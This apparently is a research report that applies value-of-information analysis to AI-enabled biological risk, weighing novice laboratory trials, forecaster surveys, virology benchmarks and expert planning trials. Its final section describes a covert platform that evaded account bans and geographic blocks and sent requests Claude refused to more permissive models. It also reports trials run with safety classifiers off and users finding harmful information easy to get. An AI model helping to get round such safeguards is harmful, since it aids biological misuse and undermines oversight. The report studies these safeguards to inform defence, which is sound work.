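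Probably neither they nor anyone else made that revision. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3's result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) and again found a median of 0.3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.005% and 1%. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed somewhat, but either many forecasters had not heard about the test or they gave it much less weight than the earlier answers implied. Either way, another measurement of the same ability would now be worth much less than evidence of how far a high score translates into success in the lab.

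The survey also suggests that safeguards are worth studying. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, the median expert estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models had to stay proprietary, companies added protection against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Those two figures are on opposite sides of the example programme's 0.5% threshold. At 1.25% the programme gains $3.75 billion a year, and at 0.4% it loses $0.5 billion. If the government thought each equally likely (an invented assumption), it would run the programme, and knowing which was true would be worth $250 million, because there is a 50% chance that it would avoid the loss. Open-weight models already exist, so the first of the three conditions is not fully met. A study of how much protection the other two provide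 without it would be directly relevant to the choice.

### Attempts and success in the example programme

EVPPI can compare two factors within the same risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are either 0.01 or 0.1 attempts a year to cause the $1 trillion outbreak, and that each attempt has either a 5% or a 10% chance of success. All four combinations are equally likely. The programme still costs $2.5 billion a year and halves the risk.

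| Attempts per year | Success per attempt | Annual risk | Yearly gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.05% | −$2.25 billion |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% | −$2.0 billion |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.5% | $0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.0% | +$2.5 billion |

The mean risk is 0.41%, and the average gain from acting is −$437.5 million, so without more information the government should not act.

Now suppose the government could learn the attempt rate. If the rate were 0.01, the programme would lose money whatever the chance of success, so the government would not start it. If the rate were 0.1, the average gain would be half of $0 plus half of $2.5 billion, or $1.25 billion, so the government would start it. There is a one-half chance that the rate is 0.1, so the information is worth $625 million.

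Learning the success rate is worth less. If the rate were 5%, acting would lose $1.125 billion on average, so the government would not act. If it were 10%, acting would either lose $2.0 billion or gain $2.5 billion, for an average gain of $250 million, so the government would act. The two rates are equally likely, so learning the rate is worth half of that gain, or $125 million.

Knowing both factors is worth $625 million, the same as knowing only the attempt rate, so the values of learning each factor separately can't be added together. Once the government knows that there are 0.1 attempts a year, acting is at least as good as not acting at either success rate, so learning the success rate can't improve its choice. A funder who had already paid to learn the attempt rate should pay nothing to learn the success rate for this decision.

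Different invented inputs reverse the order. If there were 0.05 or 0.1 attempts a year and the chance of success were 1% or 10%, learning the success rate would be worth $625 million and learning the attempt rate $125 million. The example is therefore not evidence that real research on intent is worth five times as much as research on laboratory skill.

It also doesn't account for the link between the factors in GovAI's model. Suppose the attempt rate and success rate were always either both high or both low. The annual risk would be either 0.05% or 1.0%, the mean would rise to 0.525%, and the government would act from the start. Learning either factor would reveal the other, so learning either one would be worth $1.125 billion. A funder could then choose whichever was easier to measure.

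Ease of measurement also matters, because EVPPI is the value of learning an unknown exactly, which a study may not achieve. GovAI expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about most other factors, though government agencies with private information may have more options. Suppose a study of attempts captured 10% of the $625 million, or $62.5 million, and a laboratory study captured 60% of the $125 million, or $75 million. The funder should then prefer the laboratory study, even though fully resolving its unknown would be worth less.

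### When an important factor is not worth studying

Ranking factors by their effect on the risk leaves out what anyone could do about that risk. Ranking medical research by the burden of disease has the same flaw.

Suppose the example programme cost $3.0 billion a year. Even if the success rate doubled, and the risk with it, the programme would not be justified on average, so learning the success rate alone would be worth nothing. Learning the attempt rate alone would be worth $375 million. Learning both would be worth $500 million, because the government could then fund the programme only in the worst of the four cases. Learning the success rate is useful here only if the attempt rate is also learned, so a funder who ranked the factors one at a time would overlook its value.

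A larger harm can also make information less valuable. If the outbreak cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the original programme would at least break even in all four cases. The government should then run it without studying anything first, since information about either factor would be worth nothing for this decision. GovAI's estimates imply about 2,000 expected deaths a year before the new AI abilities. At the report's value of $8.75 million per life, halving those deaths would be worth $8.75 billion a year, more than three times the programme's cost. On those figures, the government should start the programme whether or not AI adds to the danger.

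A factor can also matter without affecting the present risk, and a ranking of the causes of the risk would leave it out. The example has assumed that the programme halves the risk. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to cut the risk by 20% or by 80%. The average is still 50%, so given what it knows now, the government still should not act. But if it learned that the true figure was 80%, the average gain from acting would be $800 million a year. Knowing how well the programme works is therefore worth $400 million, more than three times as much as knowing the attackers' success rate.

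### A prototype that ranks the unknowns

*Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) describes a program that produces such rankings automatically. Marx built it over a weekend in April 2026. A language model read an American plan for biodefence and wrote out chains of events leading to harm, and the program merged near-duplicate events from different chains into one network. A language model then supplied a low, middle and high estimate for the probability of each event, along with the cost of each harmful outcome. The program then ran simulations with values drawn from those ranges and ranked the events in several ways.

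One ranking uses Birnbaum importance, the expected harm if an event is certain to happen minus the expected harm if it is certain not to. It shows where a perfect intervention would do the most good. Another ranking uses the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI).

The two rankings differ considerably. A decline in vaccine effectiveness ranks first among intermediate events by Birnbaum importance but only 13th by EVPPI. Contradictory policies among government agencies rank third by EVPPI and about 40th by Birnbaum importance. One would expect this if the best response to some large dangers is the same whatever their exact probability.

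The specific rankings deserve little weight, and Marx advises against basing decisions on them. Marx is not a biosecurity expert, a language model wrote nearly all of the code, and each input came from a single answer by a cheap model. The prompts also repeatedly triggered the language models' safety filters, so the network may omit risks that the filters blocked. That is a serious gap in a tool for studying deliberate misuse. Most of the events in the network concern natural outbreaks, animal disease and public health failures, because the biodefence plan covers all of these.

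Still, the prototype shows that the calculation is no longer the main obstacle. A funder could replace the language model's guesses with expert estimates, and the list of interventions with choices that someone is considering. The funder would also need to add the cost of each choice. Marx's formula compares interventions by the harm that remains, without subtracting their costs, but in the example programme a change in cost was enough to make learning the success rate worthless.

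### Asteroids, comets and the scope of the analysis

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applied EVPI to global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could severely damage or destroy civilization. Published estimates of the value of preventing one ranged from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett left that value out and compared risk-reduction measures by how much they reduced the probability of a catastrophe per dollar. The value of research was then the most a funder could spend on it before the overall reduction per dollar, counting the cost of the research, fell to what it would have been without research.

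In the simplified example, a funder could pay for two kinds of protection. A $7.5 billion system to track and redirect asteroids would work only against visible objects. A year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion, and would also help after a nuclear war or the impact of a dark comet that telescopes had missed.

When Barrett's analysis covered only asteroids and comets, tracking them was more cost-effective than stockpiling food in 99.9% of the simulations, and perfect information was worth $400 million. When he added nuclear war, stockpiling food became the better choice in 80% of the simulations, and the value of perfect information rose to $2 billion. The asteroid risk was the same in both analyses, but the stockpile would also help in a nuclear war.

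These amounts are not directly comparable with the other EVPIs given here. Unlike an ordinary EVPI, Barrett's measure can be positive even when the best option stays the same, if research reduces uncertainty enough and costs little. In the version without nuclear war, information would very rarely have changed the choice, so the $400 million may partly reflect this difference. The inputs were also rough, and Barrett offered the example only to illustrate the method.

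The effect of scope is more likely to apply to biology than the dollar figures are. A funder who counts only attacks that AI makes easier will undervalue general defences such as masks, and may then fund research comparing them with AI safeguards when a wider analysis would already favour masks. A wider analysis can also make the choice less certain, as it did in Barrett's example, where research on the choice became five times as valuable.

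## What did the largest laboratory trial change, and what would repeating it be worth?

Laboratory skill is one of the few factors in the risk that researchers can measure by experiment. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest such experiment so far. It cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it, but it changed their estimates of the danger only a little.

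### What the novices did

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) in a fully equipped laboratory.

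The tasks represented parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants also practised measuring small volumes of liquid and, later, measured a quantity of RNA. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. For each task, they received a goal and had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Graders did not know which group had produced the samples. An advisory board weighed the risks of publication before authorizing it.

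The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help without those classifiers, which may be more than the public versions would have helped. All participants had the same four hours of training in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five people without it.

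| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for their number, so one result near the significance threshold is weak evidence. They also divided the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The stages are not independent, because anyone who reached the fourth stage of a task had already passed the third. This is therefore weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, but it does suggest that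 the models helped people get further.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled results across the tasks. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a planned one.

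The group without AI matters too, because experts had long disagreed about what novices can do unaided. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which are standard examples of tacit knowledge. In the internet-only group, 55% managed it with no teacher, which counts against the view that such skills have to come from a mentor. Far fewer people managed to assemble DNA, a task that involves more computer analysis and for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

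It is hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates what a real attacker could do. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, they had only 156 hours, far less than the six months or more that most successful attempts take in GovAI's estimates. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

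### Too few successes to compare

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. In groups of this size, that would have meant roughly 14 successes without AI and 31 with it.

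The trial's assumed success rate for growing cells without AI, 53%, was nearly right. For assembling DNA, the assumed rates were 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. Participants had to complete all three tasks to count as successes, so one task that was much harder than expected was enough to leave very few successes in either group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

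The success rate in the internet-only group was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures), which would mean a success rate of about 12%. If AI had nearly doubled a novice's chances, a trial like this would have missed it almost two times in three. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would mean a success rate of about 17%.

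The lack of a significant difference is some evidence that AI made no difference, but it does not prove it. Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI either doubled the odds of completing the core tasks or did nothing, and gave each possibility a 50% probability. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of whom had AI. Those counts alone should lower the probability of a doubling to about 30%, and the AI group's better results on separate tasks would raise it slightly. If the trial had kept its planned 90% power and still found no significant difference, the probability of the effect it was designed to detect would have fallen from 50% to about 10%.

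The trial is poor evidence that a company can safely relax its safeguards against novices. Participants had eight weeks with models that were out of date by the time the results appeared, and the pooled range extends to a 2.6-fold effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to keep their safeguards.

### How far the forecasters moved

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%, and the virologists' were 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. But the virologists, who knew the work best, expected beginners to find it much easier than the beginners did, even in the internet-only group.

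The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change makes sense because the trial concerned only one part of one route to a catastrophe. Neither a laboratory accident nor an attack by trained scientists depends on what novices can do. The trial may not have caused the whole change, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions and three months of other news had passed. Parry and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without learning the result. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, and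 so had less reason to be surprised, the median still fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

For the example programme, the change from 0.3% to 0.2% is worth nothing, because both figures are below the 0.5% threshold and the government would not act either before or after the trial. If the programme instead cost $1.25 billion a year, the threshold would be 0.25%. The government would then have run the programme at a risk of 0.3%, for an expected gain of $250 million a year. At 0.2% it would stop, avoiding an expected loss of $250 million a year, which would cover the trial's $1.9 million cost in about three days.

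### The value of a repeat

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in 2026, with the same design and number of people but newer models. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate, from 5% to 25%, slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. The forecasters saw the trial as more closely related to the ability to make a virus than to the chance of an outbreak.

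These answers provide nearly everything an EVSI calculation needs. They give the risk a decision-maker might believe after each result, and the forecasters could allow for the repeat's errors because they knew how small it would be. They don't give the probability of each result, so the probabilities in this table are assumptions. The gains are for the original example programme, at $2.5 billion a year.

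| AI group's success | Assumed probability | Risk after the result | Yearly gain from acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.3% | −$1.0 billion | Do not act |
| 25% | 8% | 0.7% | +$1.0 billion | Act |
| 50% | 2% | 1.3% | +$4.0 billion | Act |

The average risk is 0.352%, so without a repeat the government does not act. Only the two high results would change that, and their value in billions of dollars is

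$$0.08 \times 1.0 + 0.02 \times 4.0 = 0.16$$

The EVSI is $160 million for one year's decision. Half of it comes from a result with a probability of only 2%.

If the two high results are ten times less likely, at 0.8% and 0.2%, the EVSI falls to $16 million. The trial is the same, so the drop comes entirely from the funder's beliefs about models that nobody has yet tested in this way.

The programme's cost matters as much. If it cost $1 billion a year, the threshold would be 0.2%, and the risk would stay above that after any of the three results. The government would therefore adopt the programme whatever the trial found, and the repeat would be worth nothing. With the original probabilities, the repeat has some value when the programme costs between $1.5 billion and $6.5 billion a year. The value is highest, at about $234 million, when the programme costs $1.76 billion a year, because a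 government without new evidence would then be indifferent between adopting it and not.

A cost of $1.9 million is very small compared with these amounts. Leaving aside any harm from the information, an EVSI of $160 million covers that cost if at least about 1.2% of it remains after allowing for the result becoming outdated and the chance that nobody acts on it. With an EVSI of $16 million, about 12% has to remain. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than people, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. If that is right, the main loss from a repeat is whatever else the same team could have done in that time, and a funder who subtracts only the budget will overrate the repeat. Most of the costs are fixed, though, so adding another model to a trial that is already running is straightforward.

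METR proposes in-depth trials about every six months, while companies keep using faster tests for each release. The proposal depends on developers being able to reverse a release decision. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. A trial that finishes after an open-weight release therefore comes too late to inform that release, though it could still affect the next one or a government's spending on general defences.

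Forecasters may also revise their estimates less when a result arrives than they said they would, as seems to have happened when AI models matched expert virologists in 2025. If the two high results moved the government's estimate only half as far from 0.3%, it would rise to 0.5% and 0.8%. The programme would break even in the first case and gain $1.5 billion in the second, and the EVSI of repeating the trial would be $30 million.

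### Today's estimate has to be an average

A coherent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the trial, each weighted by its probability. If someone puts the risk at 0.2% but expects the trial to leave them at 0.35% on average, they should raise their estimate now. A forecaster can still expect the trial to change their estimate, as long as the possible increases and decreases balance out on average.

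The rule is a useful check on the calculation above. With the assumed probabilities, the average is

$$0.90 \times 0.3\% + 0.08 \times 0.7\% + 0.02 \times 1.3\% = 0.352\%$$

The $160 million is therefore the value to a government that currently puts the risk at 0.352%. The panel's median after the first trial was 0.2%, which is lower than any of the three numbers in the average.

Medians across a group need not obey the rule, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next. Take three invented forecasters who each think that a low and a high result are equally likely:

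| Forecaster | Risk after a low result | Risk after a high result | Risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Each person's estimate for today is exactly the average of their estimates for the two results, so nobody has made a mistake, even though the median for today is 0.4% and the medians for the two results average 0.3%.

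This probably doesn't explain all of the panel's gap. Anyone who thinks that more success means more risk should give an estimate at or above their own estimate for the lowest result. If everyone in a group does this, the group's median should follow the same pattern, yet 0.2% is below 0.3%. A repeat could find a success rate below 5%, which would allow for lower estimates than any in the table. Parry and colleagues also report some medians for all 77 forecasters and others for the 65 who came back. Some people may also have given inconsistent answers, which is common when a survey asks about very small probabilities.

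The gap has a large effect on the value of the repeat. Suppose the government starts at 0.2% and keeps the assumed probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. It must then lower at least one of the three later estimates. If it lowers only the first, to 0.13%, the EVSI is still $160 million, because the government would not have acted on that result anyway. If it scales all three down in proportion, they become 0.17%, 0.40% and 0.74%. Only the last is above the threshold, and the EVSI is $24 million. The medians don't show which version is right. A better survey would ask each forecaster for the probability of each result and the risk after it, point out any answers that did not average to the forecaster's current estimate, and calculate a separate EVSI for each person.

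### How likely is a high result?

After the panel learned the 2025 result, its median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The assumed probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% imply an average success rate of 7.5%, broadly in line with the panel. The version in which high results are ten times less likely implies 5.25%, which is a bit low.

This is only a loose check, because the value of repeating the trial depends on the chance of a surprising result, and the panel's figure is a central guess. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, but that narrow range shows only how much the forecasters' central guesses differed. A forecaster who guesses 7% might put the probability of a result above 25% at one in ten or one in a thousand.

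Forecasters' large past errors are a reason not to make the probability of a high result tiny. They overestimated how much AI would help novices in 2025 and underestimated how soon it would match expert virologists. The models have also improved since the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A 10% chance of a high result seems more believable than a 1% chance, though nobody has the data to show it.

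A success rate of 15% would be enough for the government, because the estimated risk would then reach the programme's 0.5% threshold. This assumes that the risk rises in a straight line between the panel's answers for 5% and 25%. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result with clearer implications for policy. That would mean a success rate of about 20% and, on the same assumption, an estimated risk of 0.6%.

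The original number of participants would work fairly well for this decision. In a group of 77, a success rate of at least 15% means 12 or more people succeed. If the true rate were 7%, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 25%, it would happen about 98% of the time. So the trial could be good rule-in evidence for a programme that needs a large effect, even though it could easily miss a doubling of the odds. It would be least reliable if the true rate were close to 15%, when it would put the rate on the wrong side of the threshold almost half the time. Those errors would matter little, because acting and not acting are worth about the same near the threshold.

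### The follow-up study

Active Site has started a follow-up. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Protocol Technician*, sought people with less than two weeks of laboratory experience to join about 40 others, each working alone on similar tasks with or without an AI. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tells applicants on its *Active Site* page to expect "a rich dataset from a new 2026 novice uplift study". No results had appeared by early December 2026.

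The advertisement leaves unclear whether the 40 or so people are the whole study or only one intake. If they are the whole study, each group has about 20 people, and three successes would reach 15%. If the true rate were 7%, that would happen by chance about one time in six. A government acting on such a result would need to allow for far more false alarms than with groups of 77.

A funder considering another repeat should wait for these results if it can. A success rate near 7% would make a high result in the next trial seem less likely, and so reduce the value of running it. If the rate were 25% and the government started the programme in response, another trial would be worth paying for only if its result might lead the government to stop the programme.

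## What could each kind of study reveal, and at what cost?

Another laboratory trial of novices would take months, and it couldn't show what trained scientists can do with a model or how many people are trying to misuse one. Other studies are quicker or address those questions, but they differ greatly in how much more we could learn from them. Some of the best-known ones now produce the same result whether the danger is large or small.

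### Knowledge tests that models already pass

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each question requires picking out all the true statements from a list of four to ten, which helps explain why expert virologists average only about 22%. The test provides evidence about whether a model knows enough to help someone whose experiment has gone wrong.

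*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. Scores have kept rising since, from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

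Models can still improve on a score of 61%, but a higher score is unlikely to change a decision. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average, and every recent leading model scores far above that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the next model has a 99% chance of passing if the annual risk is high and a 98% chance if it is low. A pass would raise the example government's probability of high risk from 20% to 20.2%, but it needs about 44% to act. A failure would lower the probability to 11%. Neither result would change the government's decision not to act, so the EVSI is zero and the test would be worth nothing to this government even if it were free.

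The same system card reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on one long virology task, crossing Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for a notable result. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79. Crossing the threshold had no effect because Anthropic was already applying the safeguards that such a result would have called for. Anthropic has also dropped several older tests because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached their ceiling.

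These tests can be expensive to create. METR estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, cost $2.9 million, $1 million more than the Active Site trial. Running an existing test on another model costs much less. But METR points out that much of a test's value came from showing that models were still worse than experts, and models now beat most new tests within months.

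A new test can still be worth paying for if leading models fail it and someone would act on the result if a model passed. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on a test of whether models can predict how biological sequences will function and design better ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts at both. This result is relevant to the higher threshold, CB-2, where Anthropic has not yet concluded that the danger is present. Before paying for the full set of questions in a similar test, a funder should ask for leading models' scores on a small pilot, which would show whether they already pass.

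### Novices at a computer

Testing a model alone leaves out the user, who may ask the wrong question or fail to recognise a good answer. Zhang and colleagues tested users and models together. They gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, with or without models.

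Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. That comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. Another limitation is that the written answers came from only ten people. Still, a fourfold difference is large enough that moderate flaws in the study are unlikely to account for all of it.

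In the laboratory trial, with models of about the same age, the pooled estimate was 1.42 and the range included no effect. The two ratios measure different things, but the gap between them fits the idea that models provide knowledge more readily than skill. Hong and colleagues report that both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. They suggest people may learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text.

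Another computer study of the same kind would probably find a large effect again, and the companies already assume one. A less prominent finding from Zhang and colleagues suggests a better use for the money. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were getting less from the models than they could have. If a few hours of training closed that gap, existing trials would understate what a practised user can do. A funder could test this by adding a trained group to a planned study.

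The other finding is that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Those safeguards are now out of date. If users of today's models gave the same answer, a company would have a specific fault to fix, and companies have shown they can fix such faults quickly.

A study in which the same people do both computer tasks and laboratory work would be more useful still, because a regulator deciding which test to require needs to know whether people who do well on the computer tasks also succeed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues made some progress on this question without running a new experiment, by reviewing the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial.

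In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 (21%) succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 12 out of 29, or 41%.

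People who chose well may also have been better with their hands, so the rate for everyone could be lower. Even so, 27 of the 44 failures that had looked like poor technique (about 61%) began with a wrong choice that a better model might have prevented. A repeat with newer models is therefore more likely to find a larger effect, which makes it more valuable. A funder should require any new trial to keep its records in a form that others can reanalyse, since this costs little compared with a second trial.

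### Experts writing plans

Companies also run trials in which trained biologists write plans. These trials test people who are more capable than novices, and the writing takes days instead of months. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours over three days to write a complete procedure for making a known virus. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

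| Group | Size | Average number of critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet, but the best plan still had two critical errors. The group with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than the group with Opus 4.6, perhaps because it had four days instead of three or by chance. If chance or an extra day can change the average by a whole error, the improvement of 2.3 errors from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is also rather uncertain.

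Anthropic would have called the result notable if plans had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors. An average is a slightly awkward threshold, because an attacker needs only one workable plan. If the 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, which they surely are not, fewer than one plan in 100 would have no critical errors at an average of 4.3, and about one in seven would have none at an average of 1.8. The share of plans without a critical error would be a more direct measure, and graders already have the data to report it.

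These trials are more useful for comparing one model with the next than for estimating the chance of a successful attack. Someone could write a plan without errors and still be unable to carry it out, since Anthropic says the procedure is hard even for experts. A flawed plan could also still succeed, because someone with months to spend could find some of the mistakes by trying it.

For novel weapons, Anthropic asked ten biologists to spend up to 16 hours each planning a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Even one credible plan that the model had greatly improved would have counted as notable, and the graders found none. That threshold is sensible, but ten people are too few for the result to be reassuring. If one in 20 such biologists could produce a credible plan with the model, a trial of ten would have only a 40% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take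 59 people.

Anthropic has not published the cost of these trials. At an assumed $200 an hour, 59 people working for 16 hours each would cost about $190,000, plus the cost of recruiting them and grading their work. A company that wants to rely on the absence of a credible plan should pay for the larger group, because the cost is modest and a negative result would deserve much more confidence.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. If at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a meaningful sign that the model could plausibly have reached CB-2. Nobody gave a 4, two biology experts gave a 3, and the median was 2. Because the threshold is written down, a funder can at least estimate how likely the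 next model is to reach it.

### The missing laboratory trial

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares experienced biologists working with and without AI. The closest results concern the model's contribution alone. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a DNA-cloning procedure 79-fold. This is evidence that a model can contribute something new to laboratory work, but it doesn't show that AI makes a team of scientists more likely to finish a long project.

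GovAI's estimates indicate how much such a trial could matter. PhD biologists are about a fifth of the people GovAI considers capable of an attack with a known virus, but they account for about three-quarters of the annual chance of an epidemic because GovAI assumes they try more often. If AI doubled the share of PhD biologists who could do the laboratory work, from 20% to 40%, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.27%.

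That effect is limited. Even if every PhD biologist in the estimate could do the laboratory work, the annual chance would be about 0.62%, compared with 1.05% in GovAI's scenario where AI helps many more graduates. Experts matter more to the present risk, but there are few of them and some could already succeed without help. A trial of experts is therefore not obviously worth more than a trial of novices for known viruses, but it almost certainly is for novel weapons, because that work is far beyond novices and the companies' higher thresholds depend on what experts can do.

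Results from the group without AI would be useful on their own, because the evidence for GovAI's 20% figure is weak. The Active Site trial gave researchers a baseline for novices, and a trial of experts could provide one for the group that contributes most to GovAI's estimate.

METR expects this kind of trial to be substantially harder than the one with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, research that could be misused needs closer oversight, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. A trial would also need about 82 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%. If all 164 worked the 156 hours available to participants in the Active Site trial, their time alone would cost about $2.6 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

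A smaller study could still be useful if each scientist did some harmless tasks with a model and others without, as the ten novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did, because differences between people would then matter less. Researchers could record how long each task takes as well as whether it succeeds, since a large saving in time would show up in a smaller group. For a company deciding about CB-2, it would be important if a team with a model completed unfamiliar work that similar teams without it could not. Anthropic says it is supporting longer-term studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills, which may start to fill the gap.

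### Observed misuse

Trials test what people could do, but not how many want to do it. Companies have some evidence about that in their records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases the company disclosed in September, and by its account no company had published such evidence before. One case involved a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Two others concerned research on dangerous viruses, and two concerned toxins.

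The cases are most informative about safeguards. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers blocked the sensitive work on stronger models, so all of it took place on Anthropic's weakest ones. Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. But the toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons rather than to stop professional research on new compounds.

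Banning accounts had a limited effect, because the operator of the covert platform was back within days and later changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably distinguish good intentions from bad in advanced biology, and that a company also needs to check who its users are. The company can act on that conclusion directly, which gives monitoring an advantage over studies that require persuading another organisation to act.

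The evidence about how many people intend harm is much weaker. Anthropic chose the five cases as examples, so five is not a total, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Gounder quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Another specialist told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting round a geographic block to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

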